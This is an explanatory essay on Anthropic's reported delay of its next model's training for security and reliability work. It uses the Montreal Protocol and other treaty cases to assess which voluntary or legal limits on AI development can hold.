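On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed training its next model from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei wanted time to protect model weights from theft and make models behave more reliably. He described the delay as a precaution, not a response to an incident. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security and was now moving more than 100 others. It had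 also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Amodei considers six weeks substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The delay slows development but doesn't stop it, as smaller research projects are continuing, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models. UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* adds that the company delayed the full internal use of another model for further testing and monitoring.

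Amodei promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied with the company's progress by January. Outsiders can check whether training has started, at least through evaluators inside the company, but they can't check whether he should have been satisfied. The delay is still some evidence against the view that voluntary limits are worthless, because Anthropic slowed down nine months after dropping its promise to pause.

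The company will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained, more capable model to help develop the next one. Amodei wants a law that initially sets this wait at 60 to 90 days for all advanced developers. If a company produced a new generation every four months and made no progress during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by about 11 per cent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by 49 to 74 per cent. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working.

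### What makes a limit hold

In Barrett and Dannenberg's games, players needed no outside enforcement when the critical level was certain, because breaking a pledge lost them money, but when it was uncertain they usually gained by breaking one. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that countries facing an uncertain level must create a penalty themselves, and they point to the Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. A country that would lose more from such restrictions than it saves by staying out will want to join if it expects others to join. They also cite the MARPOL treaty on oil pollution from ships, which set technical standards for tankers. Each country gained more from adopting such a standard as more countries adopted it.

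The table compares five limits by whether others can check the measure, whether the consequence was settled beforehand, and whether the limit also binds rivals.

| Limit | Can others check it? | Consequence settled beforehand | Are rivals bound? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Largely, from production and trade | Trade restrictions | Yes | Held, and countries tightened it |
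| 1.5 °C | Yes, but late | None | Only by voluntary pledges | About to be passed |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Only partly, because it relied on the company's own tests | A pause | No | Withdrawn |
| OpenAI's Critical level | Only partly, for the same reason | Safeguards, but no ban | No | Passed, with restrictions |
| Anthropic's delay | The date, but not the standard for ending it | A longer delay if Amodei is dissatisfied | No | Still in force in early December |

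Five cases can't prove which condition matters most, and the Montreal Protocol also benefited from cheap substitutes. But Anthropic's promise shows that setting a consequence in advance isn't enough if the company that would suffer it can cancel it. A measure that others can check isn't enough either, since nobody seriously disputes the temperature record.

Amodei's proposed law would meet more of the conditions. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block training or release if they judged the risk unacceptable. All the leading American companies would face the same rule, so none would fall behind another by obeying it. Regulators would still need to define "unacceptable", and the law would not bind companies in China. According to Mathur, Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. If each wait delayed American developers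 by the full 60 to 90 days and Chinese developers never waited, two to six waits would use up the lead.
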